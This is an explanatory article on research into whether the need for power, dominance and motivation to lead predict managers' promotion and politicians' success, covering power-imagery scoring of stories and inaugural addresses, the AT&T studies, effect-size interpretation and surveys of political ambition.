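# Need for power, dominance and persistence as predictors of political and business success

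## What counts as power and how its predictors are measured

Personality and organisational psychologists study whether measurable traits, such as a wish for power, a dominant manner or persistence, distinguish the people who gain power as managers, chief executives, founders or elected politicians. Zaccaro, in *Trait-Based Perspectives of Leadership* (2007), traced the quantitative research back to Francis Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869), which presented leadership as an inherited quality of extraordinary people. Reviews by the psychologists Stogdill in 1948 and Mann in 1959 persuaded many researchers that traits explained little about leadership, and the major textbooks repeated that conclusion for decades. Both reviews covered only whom members of leaderless groups come to see as their leader, but later writers often cited them as evidence about how well leaders perform. Traits came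 back into favour from the 1980s, when new analyses challenged the evidence behind the earlier conclusion.

### Power and its stand-ins

Power is control over resources, decisions or other people's outcomes. Most social psychologists define it slightly more narrowly. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, defined it as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". "Asymmetric" means that one side is more dependent than the other. "Valued" matters because a manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the staff who want one. Magee and Galinsky distinguished power from status, which is the respect a person receives from others, and from influence, which power may or may not produce. If power meant influence, the finding that powerful people are influential would be true by definition.

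Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, listed 23 definitions, starting with the sociologist Max Weber's. They judged the definition of power as control over resources too restrictive, since a member of a work group can get their way without being the manager or controlling anything the others need. They instead defined power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, broadened the concept further to include two kinds of power that are hard to detect in personnel files or election returns: the power to keep issues from coming up for decision, and the power to shape what people regard as natural or fair.

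Researchers cannot observe control directly across thousands of careers, so they use proxies. The simplest is whether someone has held an office such as chief executive, mayor or member of parliament. Office is public and hard to fake, but counting office-holders treats ceremonial and executive presidents as equals and leaves out the advisers and donors they consult. Rank within an organisation gives a finer scale, but it still misses people low in the hierarchy whom others cannot do without, such as Magee and Galinsky's example of a subordinate whose supervisor depends on her technical expertise.

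Pay is a convenient measure of power because it is well recorded. Studies of chief executives often treat the chief's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives as a sign of power over the other four. But a high salary can also reward a scarce skill, and a well-paid surgeon may have no authority over anyone. *Top Management Team Power in China* (2019) compared a pay-based proxy with a broader measure of executives' power in Chinese listed firms and found no evidence that the proxy did better. Firm size measures how much a chief executive has under them but is a poor guide to how free they are to use it. A founder who owns a mid-sized company outright can do things that the hired head of a much larger one would need the board's consent to do.

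The last measure is rated influence, where colleagues or experts judge how much sway someone has. It is the only one of the five that captures informal power, but raters may be reporting respect or visibility instead. According to Bettache and colleagues, power and status are nearly the same thing in some societies and entirely disconnected in others, so this confusion is a bigger problem in some places than in others.

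### Gaining a position and performing well in it

Leader emergence means being chosen, promoted or seen as a leader. Leader effectiveness means how well someone performs once in a leading role. Zaccaro cited evidence that the traits predicting the two do not fully overlap. In a 1988 study, Luthans compared managers who won rapid promotion with managers whose units performed well and whose subordinates were motivated, and the comparison suggested that different traits may lie behind the two kinds of success. Zaccaro also set out a respectable argument that the same traits should predict both, because people have an idea of what a good leader is like and pick candidates who fit it.

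Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026), in *How do you identify a good manager?*, randomly assigned managers to teams in a laboratory and measured how much each manager added to the team's performance, after allowing for the skill of the individual members. People who had volunteered to be managers did worse than people chosen by lot. Skill at economic decisions strongly predicted a manager's performance, and demographic characteristics did not. Still, LinkedIn career data showed that participants who did well in the laboratory were substantially more likely to win promotions.

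Emergence, or who becomes a leader, is the outcome that matters for predicting who ends up with power. Evidence on effectiveness is relevant only to the extent that organisations promote people who perform well. This limits how useful the largest summaries are here. *Great man or great myth?* (Hoffman, Woehr and colleagues, 2011) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that pooled 187 studies of 25 traits and skills and deliberately excluded emergence. Its figures describe how well leaders did, so they can't be used to estimate a person's chances of becoming one.

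### Traits and four ways of measuring them

Many of the studies describe personality with the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits. Openness is curiosity and a liking for new ideas and experiences. Conscientiousness is the tendency to be organised, hard-working, dutiful and self-controlled. Extraversion is the tendency to be sociable, energetic and assertive. Agreeableness is the tendency to be cooperative, trusting and considerate. Neuroticism is proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood, and some researchers reverse the score and call it emotional stability. How well a trait predicts rank depends on the setting. Magee and Galinsky cited research in which conscientiousness predicted rank better than extraversion in an engineering firm, while extraversion predicted it better in a consulting firm.

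Researchers usually measure such traits by asking people about themselves. Self-report is cheap and covers almost anything, but its main weakness is that people shade their answers towards what others admire. It is also fairly obvious when a questionnaire is about dominance. Sturm and Antonakis pointed out that when the same person reports both the trait and the outcome, a general habit of giving high or low answers inflates the correlation between them.

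Ratings by peers or experts avoid the problem of people flattering themselves, but the rater usually knows how successful the person became. A historian who knows that a man became president can easily find signs of drive in his schooldays. A similar halo may affect the ratings that researchers use as outcomes. Across all traits, Hoffman and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.29 with other people's ratings of a leader's effectiveness and 0.21 with objective indices. But for energy and cognitive ability, the correlation with objective indices was higher, so a halo cannot be the whole explanation.

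Researchers measure the need for power by having trained coders count themes in stories or speeches. This method works for people who would never fill in a questionnaire, including those who have died. But a text may be a poor sample of its author because it is short and written for a particular occasion, and in politics somebody else may have drafted it. In the same meta-analysis, projective tests, which typically ask people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures, had an average correlation with effectiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.27 for paper-and-pencil tests and 0.30 for performance exercises. This comparison is rough because the three methods did not all measure the same traits.

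Tests taken before a career begins, such as those the Nordic armies gave to young conscripts, measure traits before career success can affect them. Magee and Galinsky argued that holding power changes how people think and act, in ways that help them keep it and gain more. An executive who scores high on assertiveness at fifty may therefore have been a timid trainee. The main weakness of the early tests is that they were designed for other purposes, such as sorting recruits, so researchers decades later can use only what the tests happened to measure. Early testing also doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a wealthy family that raises both a son's score and his chances of a directorship.

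### Reading a correlation

Most findings in this field are correlations, written r, which run from -1 to 1 and describe how closely two measures move together. A correlation is easiest to interpret in standard deviations, which measure how widely people spread around the average (on a bell-shaped scale, about 95% of people fall within two standard deviations of the average). If r is 0.3, people one standard deviation above average on the trait are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the outcome.

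The square of r is the share of variance that two measures have in common, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. An r of 0.3 gives 9%, which critics of personality research often describe as "only 9%". Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, called squaring r misleading. Suppose someone tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates 0.447 with the total winnings and the dime's 0.894, a two-to-one ratio that matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which wrongly suggests that a dime is worth four nickels. People still use the squares to describe what share of an outcome a trait explains because they add up to 100% when the causes are independent.

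Funder and Ozer proposed treating a correlation of 0.1 as small, 0.2 as medium and 0.3 as large. They suggested distrusting correlations of 0.4 or more in psychology, because large samples and replications rarely confirm them. For comparison, the pain relief from ibuprofen and similar drugs is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14, and height correlates with weight at 0.44 among American adults.

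Measurement error, such as a test giving the same person somewhat different scores each time, is one of two things that make an observed correlation smaller than the real one. The standard correction divides the observed r by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, which run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect instrument. If a study finds r = 0.20 using a trait scale with a reliability of 0.8 and an outcome rating with a reliability of 0.6, the corrected figure is 0.20 / √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.29. That is an estimate for the trait itself, and anyone who selects people with the actual questionnaire still gets 0.20. A standard way of calculating the corrected figure's margin of error treats the reliabilities as known, when they too are estimates, so the figure is less certain than it looks. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019)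 presents a more conservative method because the usual ones perform poorly in small samples.

The second is range restriction. Among professional basketball players, height does little to predict who scores most, because everyone on the court is tall. Similarly, a study of only senior executives may find that ambition hardly matters, because unambitious people stopped competing for those jobs twenty years earlier. If a trait and an outcome correlate at 0.3 in the whole population, and both follow a bell curve, a study of only the top tenth on the trait will find a correlation of about 0.13. Selecting the top tenth on the outcome lowers the correlation just as much, a point that *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) makes with simulated university admissions. Hoffman and colleagues found an average correlation between traits and effectiveness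 of 0.33 for low-level managers and 0.26 for middle and upper ones. Range restriction would produce that drop, but a simpler possible explanation is that results at the top depend more on events outside the leader's control.

Formulas can also correct for range restriction, but they deserve some suspicion. They assume, among other things, that the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it is equally wide at every level of the trait. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of research on admissions tests, warned that violating these assumptions can inflate the result. It also argued that test researchers readily apply corrections that raise their figures and tend to skip those that lower them.

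If a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with success, someone 2 standard deviations above average on the trait, higher than about 98% of people, can be expected to be 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, standard deviations above average in success. This is a modest advantage. Outcomes vary widely around that estimate, and roughly one in four such people will still end up below average.

Now take 100,000 people and pick the 1,000 who make up the top 1% on the trait. If the trait had nothing to do with the outcome, about 10 of them would reach the top 1% on the outcome by luck. With r = 0.3, about 56 do. More than 940 of the 1,000 fail, and yet their odds were between five and six times those of the population as a whole. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

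| Correlation | Best guess for a person 2 standard deviations up on the trait | Chance that someone in the top 1% on the trait reaches the top 1% on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 above average | about 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 above average | about 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 above average | about 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 above average | about 13% |

With r still at 0.3, about 94% of the people in the top 1% on the outcome are outside the top 1% on the trait. As a group, the top 1% on the outcome average only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the trait. All of these figures assume that scores are normally distributed and that the relationship is the same at the extremes as in the middle. Few studies have enough people at the extremes to check the second assumption. Top jobs are also often much rarer than one in a hundred. Someone in the top 1% on the trait has about a 0.85% chance of reaching the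 top one in a thousand on the outcome, which is low but more than eight times the base rate.

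## The need for power in managers and presidents

In the 1930s the Harvard psychologist Henry Murray studied personality through stories instead of questionnaires, because he thought people could not report accurately on the needs that drive them. In his Thematic Apperception Test, people look at a series of ambiguous pictures and tell a story about each. In the 1950s David McClelland and his colleagues turned this clinical technique into a measure, starting with the need for achievement, a concern with doing things well. David Winter, who worked mainly on power, wrote the manual researchers now use to learn the scoring and extended the method to speeches.

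Psychologists call a need measured in this way an implicit motive. It is a lasting preference for a kind of reward, which they infer from a person's stories or speeches. The need for power is the implicit motive to have an impact on other people. In a chapter of *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (Post, 2003), Winter wrote that people who score high on it gravitate towards teaching, therapy and journalism as well as business, since all of these let them affect how others behave. This limits how well the motive can predict who gains power, because a schoolteacher, for example, can satisfy a strong need for power while controlling very little outside the classroom.

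### Scoring a text for power imagery

To develop the scoring rules, researchers aroused a motive in one group of people but not in another, asked both groups for stories, and kept the themes that the aroused group used more often. Winter's rules for power list six themes: taking forceful actions that affect others, controlling people, trying to persuade them, giving unsolicited help or advice, impressing people or caring about reputation, and provoking a strong emotion in someone else.

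A coder goes through the text sentence by sentence and decides whether each one contains any of these. This is how the rules would apply to an invented story of 72 words:

| Sentence | Power image? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The new director arrived before anyone else. | No | Arriving early affects nobody, and her job title alone doesn't count |
| She had read every file over the weekend and wanted the clinic's figures to be the best in the county. | No | This is a standard of excellence, which counts towards achievement |
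| At nine she told the surgeons that the old rota was finished. | Yes | She controls what other people do |
| Her words left Dr Hale, who had run the place for years, shaking with anger. | Yes | Her action provokes a strong emotion in someone else |
| Afterwards she sat with him in the corridor, because she was fond of him and hated the quarrel. | No | Warm feelings and distress at a rift count towards affiliation |

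Two power images in 72 words is about 28 per thousand words, the unit Winter used to score speeches. That is more than four times the average for an American president's inaugural address, but the difference mostly shows how unstable the score is in a short text. If a second coder decided that Dr Hale's anger didn't count, the figure would fall to 14. Researchers therefore collect several stories from each person and train their coders on sentences that experts have already scored. *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (Ring, 2026) gives the usual standard for a trained coder as agreement above 0.85 with the experts.

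Coding by hand takes so long that it has held the field back. Programs that searched for listed words never replaced human coders, because motive imagery depends on the whole sentence. Language models do much better. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes models trained on 85,028 sentences. The models' power scores for individual people agreed with human scores at 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the models cut coding time by more than 99%. Where the models and the original coders strongly disagreed, three new coders sided with the models in 85% of cases.

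Agreement is weaker on single sentences. Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) reported correlations near or above 0.85 between their own model and hand scoring of the practice sentences in Winter's manual. When Ring ran three models on those 1,358 sentences, the correlations for power were 0.78 for the model by Pang and colleagues, 0.65 for the one from the 2025 paper and 0.61 for a third. Lower correlations are expected for single sentences, because errors partly cancel out when a researcher adds up a person's whole output. But some of the errors are not random. In one practice sentence, old friends laugh about the time one of them pushed the other through the ice on a river. Experts score it for both power and affiliation. One model scored it for both, another only for power, and the third for neither. Ring (2026), in *Motivational Computing*, reported that the model by Pang and colleagues, which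 was trained on more than 350,000 sentences, is still unreliable on idiom and metaphor. Political speeches are full of both. Ring advised researchers to check the model's scores by hand, particularly on kinds of text it was not trained on.

### Why not just ask people?

People's answers about whether they want power are almost unrelated to what their stories show, so asking them directly, though much simpler, would not measure the same thing. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people who had both written stories and described their own motives. For power, the correlation between the two measures was 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was 0.12 for affiliation and 0.14 for achievement.

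McClelland's explanation was that two separate systems guide behaviour. One is emotional, and in a person with a high need for power it makes having an impact enjoyable. The other consists of the person's values, goals and self-image. A manager may sincerely believe she dislikes bossing people about, yet feel happy on days when everyone does what she suggests. Köllner and Schultheiss also expected the correlation to be lowest for power because people are reluctant to admit to wanting it. Their result fits that prediction, but the confidence intervals for the three motives overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

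A correlation near zero could mean that one of the two methods doesn't measure a motive. Researchers can defend the story method only by showing that its scores predict what people go on to do. Findings about the implicit need for power also don't automatically apply to people who say they want to lead, whom psychologists study separately under the name of motivation to lead.

### The leadership motive pattern

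Winter described people with a strong need for power as successful managers who keep up the morale of their staff. But his chapter also lists drawbacks: they are susceptible to flattery, take extreme risks, give little weight to moral considerations and are prone to aggression and heavy drinking.

McClelland reconciled these findings by distinguishing personalised from socialised power. People with a personalised need for power want influence for their own sake, while those with a socialised need want to use it for other people or an institution. Researchers tell the two apart by looking for signs of self-restraint in the stories, usually by counting how often the word "not" appears. This index is crude (the story about the clinic would score zero), but it seems to have some validity. McClelland and Burnham (1976) reported in *Power Is the Great Motivator* that when a writer's stories combined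 power imagery with restraint, the heroes tended to use power for someone else's benefit. These writers controlled their drinking and tended to be elected to more offices. People whose stories had plenty of power imagery but no restraint were ruder, drank too much, tried to exploit others sexually and collected fancy cars and big offices.

The leadership motive pattern combines a high need for power, a low need for affiliation and high self-restraint. A high need for power should help because managers work through other people, and someone who enjoys influencing others will keep wanting to do it for years. A low need for affiliation should help because a manager has to apply rules evenly. McClelland and Burnham gave the example of an employee who asks for time off to look after a sick spouse. A manager who needs to be liked agrees almost without thinking, and the rest of the office regards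 the exception as unfair. McClelland and Burnham saw President Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon as the same mistake on a larger scale. Self-restraint should help by directing the manager's desire for influence towards the organisation's goals.

These reasons explain why such a person would do the job well, but they don't directly explain promotion by a superior, who might prefer somebody friendlier.

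McClelland and Burnham's own evidence also concerned job performance. They surveyed more than 50 managers in a large American company and judged each by the morale of the manager's subordinates. More than 70% of the managers had a higher need for power than the average person. But good and poor managers differed most in whether their need for power exceeded their need to be liked. It did for 80% of the better sales managers and 10% of the poorer ones. In research, product development and operations, the figures were 73% and 22%. Managers with a strong but unrestrained need for power inspired team spirit but ran badly organised offices, and their teams tended to fall apart when the manager left.

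The gap between good and poor managers is very large, and there are reasons to be wary of it. Burnham ran a consulting firm, and the managers were attending workshops meant to improve their effectiveness. The study also measured motives and morale in people who were already managers. The finding that bears on who gets power is that most of them scored higher than the average person on need for power, but this doesn't have to mean that the motive helped them become managers. Running a department may make people think more about influence, and managers asked to write stories at a management workshop may well write about managing.

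### Following managers over time

McClelland and Boyatzis (1982) avoided both problems by scoring stories first and then following managers at AT&T, the American telephone company, for 16 years. They used fixed cut-offs to decide which managers had the full leadership motive pattern. *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors* (2016), which reviews this research, reports that managers with the pattern had reached significantly higher levels of promotion after eight years and again after 16. The exception was technical managers, whose advancement depended more on their professional contribution than on leading people. For them, as in lower-level management, the need for achievement helped instead.

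McClelland and Boyatzis's study of AT&T managers is the strongest evidence that the need for power helps people rise. Promotion is a direct measure of gaining power, and the managers wrote the stories used to assess their motives before their first year, so a promotion in the sixteenth year cannot have influenced the stories. But AT&T was then a telephone monopoly with a tall hierarchy and many procedures, which made it close to ideal for restrained people who like influence and don't mind disappointing colleagues. And because McClelland and Boyatzis treated this combination of traits as something a manager either had or lacked, the study cannot show how much of the advantage came from the need for power and how much from the other two traits.

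Cornelius and Lane (1984), in *The power motive and managerial success*, tested the pattern in a company that taught second languages. They studied all 21 managers of its teaching centres and 18 curriculum directors. The pattern was unrelated to how well they did their administrative work or to their staff's morale. Among the first-line supervisors, the need for affiliation, but not the need for power, predicted good performance and favourable attitudes among subordinates.

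Researchers usually cite this study as evidence against the theory, and the pattern did fail to predict good management. But Cornelius and Lane found that managers with the pattern tended to hold posts at the more important, prestigious centres, even though they were no better at running them. With only 39 people in one company, this result could easily be due to chance, and managers of important centres may have come to write more about power because of where they worked. Still, it agrees with the AT&T result on the outcome that the two studies share. It would also fit Weidmann and colleagues' finding that volunteers made worse managers than people chosen by lot.

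More recent studies have challenged the idea that a need for affiliation holds managers back. Steinmann and colleagues (2015) measured each motive by degree, without cut-offs, and looked at how the motives worked in combination. Across several types of organisation, a high need for affiliation was associated with greater career success for leaders and with followers meeting more of their goals, if the leader also had a strong and restrained need for power. In the 2016 study of 70 pairs of leaders and followers, leaders with high power and achievement motives reported more career success if they were also high in affiliation. Their followers were more satisfied but did not perform better.

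*Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors* attributes the change to differences in how managers work. Firms have fewer layers of management than AT&T had, and managers spend more of their time coaching staff and maintaining networks. Another possibility is that "affiliation" covers two things. Boyatzis suggested in the 1970s that some people fear rejection and so avoid giving criticism, while others take an interest in people and can criticise them without worrying about the friendship. Affiliation would look useful in a sample with more people of the second kind.

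Either explanation could be right, but it is too early to replace the old pattern with a new one. Seventy pairs is a very small sample for detecting an effect that depends on three motives at once, and such interactions often fail to replicate. The leaders also reported their own career success when they wrote their stories. The AT&T study remains the better evidence on promotion over many years.

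The evidence on the need for power itself is mixed. The 2016 review cites several studies that linked it to better leadership, and three that found no relation to effectiveness or a negative one. There is less support for the idea that restraint determines whether the need for power helps. The few studies that directly tested the combination of power and restraint either found no effect or found that its value depended on the organisation.

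### Presidents and power imagery

Donley and Winter (1970) measured the need for power in twelve presidents, from Theodore Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, by scoring their inaugural addresses, because presidents don't write stories about ambiguous pictures for researchers to score. Nearly all presidents give an inaugural address, on the same occasion and at the same point in their term. Time reported that Theodore Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy scored highest, with 8.3 power images per thousand words, followed by Harry Truman with 7.3 and Lyndon Johnson with 6.8.

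Winter later extended the counts to every president elected in his own right, back to George Washington. The 36 men up to Bill Clinton averaged 6.5 power images per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 2. Truman (12.0) and Kennedy (11.8) were now well ahead of everyone else. Theodore Roosevelt had dropped to 4.1, the third-lowest score.

Roosevelt gave only one inaugural address, so both counts come from the same speech. Winter had probably revised the scoring rules in between, which would explain why the numbers are on a different scale. But the revision could explain Roosevelt's drop from joint first among twelve presidents to near the bottom of the list only if the two sets of rules define power imagery differently. Every correlation between presidents' motives and their records depends on which set of rules a researcher uses.

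With the later scores, the need for power correlates at 0.40 with historians' ratings of a president's greatness, at 0.40 with attempts to assassinate him, and at 0.52 with the country entering a war during his term. Winter (2011), in *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?*, reported a correlation of 0.41 with greatness and noted that this accounts for only about 17% of the variance. With about 35 presidents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.09 and 0.65. Washington's need for power was almost a standard deviation below the average, and Abraham Lincoln's was only slightly above it.

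Spangler and House (1991) tested the leadership motive pattern on presidents, using scores for power, the other motives and restraint. These scores explained up to 59% of the variance in presidential performance. That is equivalent to a correlation of 0.77, almost twice the size at which Funder and Ozer advised distrusting a result.

The biggest problem is that there had been only 40 presidents by 1991. If a researcher predicted their performance from eight terms, made up of four scores and some combinations of them, the equation would "explain" about 20% of the variance by chance, even if motives had nothing to do with performance. If the researcher tried five unrelated measures of performance and picked the best result, the expected figure would be a little over 30%. So 59% is more than luck would normally produce, but a good part of it could be luck. The standard correction for eight terms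 reduces it to 48%, but doesn't account for 59% being the best of several results, as "up to" implies.

A related analysis by House, Spangler and Woycke (1990) gave lower figures. Motives and charisma together accounted for 37% of the variance in overall presidential performance, 41% in economic performance and 45% in domestic social performance. These figures are still high, and reaching them required adding charisma as a predictor. Spangler and House did not find the combined effect of power and restraint on which the pattern is supposed to depend.

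The most familiar objection to this research is that presidents use speechwriters. Jon Favreau wrote Barack Obama's 2009 inaugural address, which had 13.8 power images per thousand words, a higher rate than for any president up to Clinton. Winter replied that presidents choose writers who can express a president's thoughts in words the president is comfortable saying. Favreau began with an hour of notes on what Obama wanted, and the two passed the draft back and forth four or five times. Winter's reply is reasonable for Obama, though it may not hold for presidents who paid less attention to their drafts. Repeating a single word can also distort a score. John McCain's 2008 speech accepting the Republican nomination had 17.3 power images per thousand words, largely because he kept repeating "fight".

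But errors of this sort should mostly weaken a correlation, so speechwriters cannot be the reason 59% is so high. A more serious worry is that a speech reflects the president's situation as well as his personality. A president who takes office during a confrontation with a foreign rival will talk about strength and threats whatever his private motives are, and he is also more likely to end up in a war. His speech would then predict the war even if his need for power did nothing to cause it.

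Some studies of other leaders used less scripted material. According to Winter's chapter in Post's volume, Margaret Hermann scored press conferences by 45 world leaders and found that those high in power motivation followed more independent and confrontational foreign policies. Winter scored interviews with 22 political leaders in southern Africa, and experts rated the power-motivated ones as more likely to start or continue armed conflict. The experts also estimated each leader's power motivation themselves, but these estimates were almost unrelated to their ratings of how likely he was to use force. So the scoring detected something the experts had missed, or at least had not labelled as a need for power. These studies make it harder to dismiss the presidential findings as the work of speechwriters. They do less to answer the other objection, since leaders who are already in a conflict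 will also talk about it in interviews.

A leader's scores also change over time. Benito Mussolini's speeches contained more power imagery and less affiliation imagery after he met Hitler in September 1937. Obama's achievement imagery rose sharply after his party lost the House of Representatives in 2010. Winter sensibly treats motives as partly lasting and partly a response to events, but this makes a single inaugural address a weak basis for describing a person.

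The choice of outcome also matters. Historians rate presidents' greatness decades later, when they know how everything turned out. If they give extra credit to wartime presidents, a link between power imagery and war would produce a link between power imagery and greatness, even if power-motivated presidents governed no better than the rest. George W. Bush is an awkward case for the theory. He had quite high power motivation and took the country into two wars, but, as Winter acknowledged, most observers did not consider him a great president. War is a more objective outcome than greatness, but it is also very common. Winter predicted in 2010 that the United States might enter another war under Obama, and counted the 2011 air attacks on Libya as a probable success. By that standard, the same prediction would have succeeded for nearly all modern presidents.

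*What Does Trump Really Want?* applied the same method to Donald Trump's 2017 inaugural address, which scored very high for power and achievement and about average for affiliation. According to the paper, high achievement motivation often leaves political leaders frustrated with the political process. Knights (2018) argued in *Achievement motivation and presidential effectiveness* that the effect of achievement motivation depends on how a president expresses it.

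### Does the need for power win elections?

The need for power is a much weaker predictor of winning office than of what presidents do once they are in it. In Winter's data, the correlation between a president's need for power and his share of the popular vote was −0.04. The need for achievement did no better, and the need for affiliation had a slightly negative correlation with vote share.

Presidents won by larger margins and were more likely to be re-elected when their mix of power, achievement and affiliation motives resembled the public's. In *Leader appeal, leader performance, and the motive profiles of leaders and followers*, Winter measured the public's motives by scoring the popular literature of the time. The closeness of the match had a correlation of 0.64 with share of the vote and −0.38 with rated greatness, so historians tended to give lower ratings to presidents whose motives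 were closer to the public's.

If this is right, no particular level of the need for power is best for winning elections. A strong need for power would help a candidate only if the country were preoccupied with power. But presidents give inaugural addresses after the election, and one who has just won easily may have a better sense of what the public wants to hear, or less need to say anything jarring. Range restriction may also hide an effect, because only winners give inaugural addresses.

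Candidates' announcement speeches avoid both problems, since losers give them too and nobody has voted yet. Winter scored those from the 1976 campaign and compared the scores with how the candidates behaved. Candidates high in power motivation took more extreme positions, relied more on small donations and spent more time in New Hampshire before its early primary. They also stayed in the race longer, while achievement-motivated candidates tended to drop out when their chances became poor. This suggests that the need for power could help people reach office by keeping them going against long odds that more calculating rivals would refuse. But this was one campaign with a small field, and the correlation between power motivation and persisting at long odds (0.49) was not statistically significant.

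In the 2008 presidential election, the candidates who used the most power imagery lost. Seven of them, including Mitt Romney, Bill Richardson and Dennis Kucinich, averaged 15.1 power images per thousand words in their announcement speeches, more than almost all the major candidates Winter had studied since 1976. None of the seven won a nomination. Obama, who won both the Democratic nomination and the presidency, had 11.2, slightly below the average for the field. In the speeches accepting their parties' nominations, he had 9.2 and McCain had 17.3. One election can't show that the need for power doesn't help candidates, and the comparison doesn't measure whether it affects who runs.

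Aliotta (1988) tested whether the need for power predicts influence among Supreme Court justices by scoring the testimony that 15 of them gave at their confirmation hearings between 1925 and 1984. Those who used more power imagery went on to write more of the Court's majority opinions, which set out its binding reasoning. Justices higher in achievement or affiliation wrote fewer. The sample is tiny, and the chief justice often decides who writes an opinion. But the nominees were mostly answering questions without a script, and they testified before they had the influence that their scores predicted. In correlations between inaugural addresses and election results, by contrast, the speech comes after the election.

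## The conscious wish to lead and the decision to run for office

The presidents and candidates whose speeches Winter scored had already decided to seek office, a step most people never take. Voters, boards and senior managers mostly choose among people who have stood, applied or agreed to be considered, so a trait that makes people willing to put themselves forward can affect who holds power even if it has no effect on which of them is chosen. Suppose a town has 1,000 people who would do equally well on the council, and half of them are ambitious. If the ambitious half are four times as likely to stand, and voters pick among the candidates at random, about four out of five councillors will be ambitious.

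Psychologists call the conscious wish to take leadership roles "motivation to lead" and measure it with questionnaires. It is separate from the need for power, so the AT&T results don't apply to it.

### Enjoyment, duty and not counting the cost

In *Toward a theory of individual differences and leadership*, Chan and Drasgow (2001) introduced the concept of motivation to lead, which they defined as a lasting difference between people that affects whether they take on leadership training, roles and responsibilities, and how hard and how long they try once they are leading. Across three samples from different occupations and cultures, they found that this motivation took three forms.

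The first form of motivation to lead is enjoyment, which researchers call affective-identity motivation. People who score high on it like being in charge and think of themselves as leaders. The second is duty, or social-normative motivation, and a typical questionnaire item is about whether people feel obliged to lead when asked. The third is willingness to lead without weighing personal gains and losses, or noncalculative motivation. People who score high on it will take charge of a project without expecting any privileges in return. A surgeon who runs her department only because she thinks she ought to could score high on duty and low on enjoyment.

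Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, gave a short version of the questionnaire to 750 university students in Singapore. Enjoyment of leading and a sense of duty to lead correlated at 0.52, but willingness to lead without weighing the personal disadvantages correlated at only 0.11 with enjoyment and 0.20 with duty. A total score therefore combines some motives that are only weakly related. Many researchers have measured only one or two of these motives, usually including enjoyment, and called the result motivation to lead.

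### What the wish to lead predicts

*Motivation to lead* (Badura, Grijalva and colleagues, 2020), the largest summary, pooled 1,154 effect sizes from 100 studies. In general, people who scored higher on the three forms were more likely to emerge as leaders and performed better when leading. Because the forms had different origins and were only modestly correlated, Badura and colleagues recommended treating them as three separate motives.

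They also tested a model in which personality affects the wish to lead, which in turn affects leadership. An extraverted trainee, for example, might enjoy taking charge, ask for her own team and become its leader. The three forms of the wish to lead explained part of the link between leadership and the Big Five, gender, cognitive ability, confidence in leading and past experience as a leader. The rest of the link must have other explanations, such as that talkative people may get noticed whether or not they want to lead.

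This shows that personality matters partly through the wish to lead. It doesn't show how much the wish would improve a prediction for someone whose personality scores are already known. A path model also can't establish which variable came first when the data are correlations collected at one time. In the model, past leadership experience is one cause of the wish, but people who like leading will also have gained more of that experience.

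The finding on performance seems to conflict with Weidmann and colleagues' experiment, in which volunteers made worse managers than people chosen by lot. This may be because much research on leaders' effectiveness relies on ratings, and a keen leader may look more effective than she is. Weidmann and colleagues measured what the teams produced, so their experiment is better evidence on whether wanting the job makes someone good at it, though it tested only one kind of task in a laboratory.

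The forms of motivation to lead differ a good deal in how closely they relate to leadership emergence. Kennedy and colleagues asked students whether they planned to become leaders or managers in the near future. This intention correlated at 0.59 with enjoyment of leading, 0.45 with a sense of duty and 0.06 with willingness to lead without personal benefit, so the students most willing to lead on those terms were hardly more likely than others to plan on it. The correlation with enjoyment is weaker evidence than it looks, because correcting for measurement error raises it to about 0.78, which suggests that "I like leading" and "I plan to lead" are close to being the same answer. A plan to lead also doesn't show that a student will later become a leader.

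Hong, Catano and Liao (2011) found in *Leader emergence* that people who scored high on enjoyment of leading tended to take the lead in discussions with no appointed leader, while those who scored high on a sense of duty to lead tended to do so in long-running project teams. Perhaps whoever speaks up first comes to lead a brief discussion, while members of a long project have time to notice who does the tedious work.

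A very strong wish to lead can make colleagues less likely to see someone as a leader. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Curvilinear Effect of Motivation to Lead on Leadership Emergence*, followed 639 employees in 159 self-managed teams at a Chinese vehicle manufacturer. They measured motivation to lead, using items mainly about enjoyment, and months later asked team members to rate one another as leaders. Ratings rose with motivation up to a point and then fell. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall to team members seeing a very eager person as a threat to their own standing and undermining that person. In teams without a shared sense of purpose, ratings rose less and began to fall at a lower level of motivation.

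The time gap makes this a better design than a single survey. But everyone in a team held the same rank, so the outcome was informal influence rather than promotion. A boss may not mind eagerness that colleagues resent. Cheng and colleagues also noted that Chinese culture favours moderation, so the downturn may be milder or absent elsewhere.

### How few people run for office

Political scientists use the term nascent ambition for the earliest stage of wanting office. In surveys, it means that a person has ever considered running. Most people don't meet even this loose definition. In Change Research's *The Gender Gap in Political Ambition Persists in 2026* (2026), 28% of 2,006 registered American voters said they had thought about running for local, state or national office.

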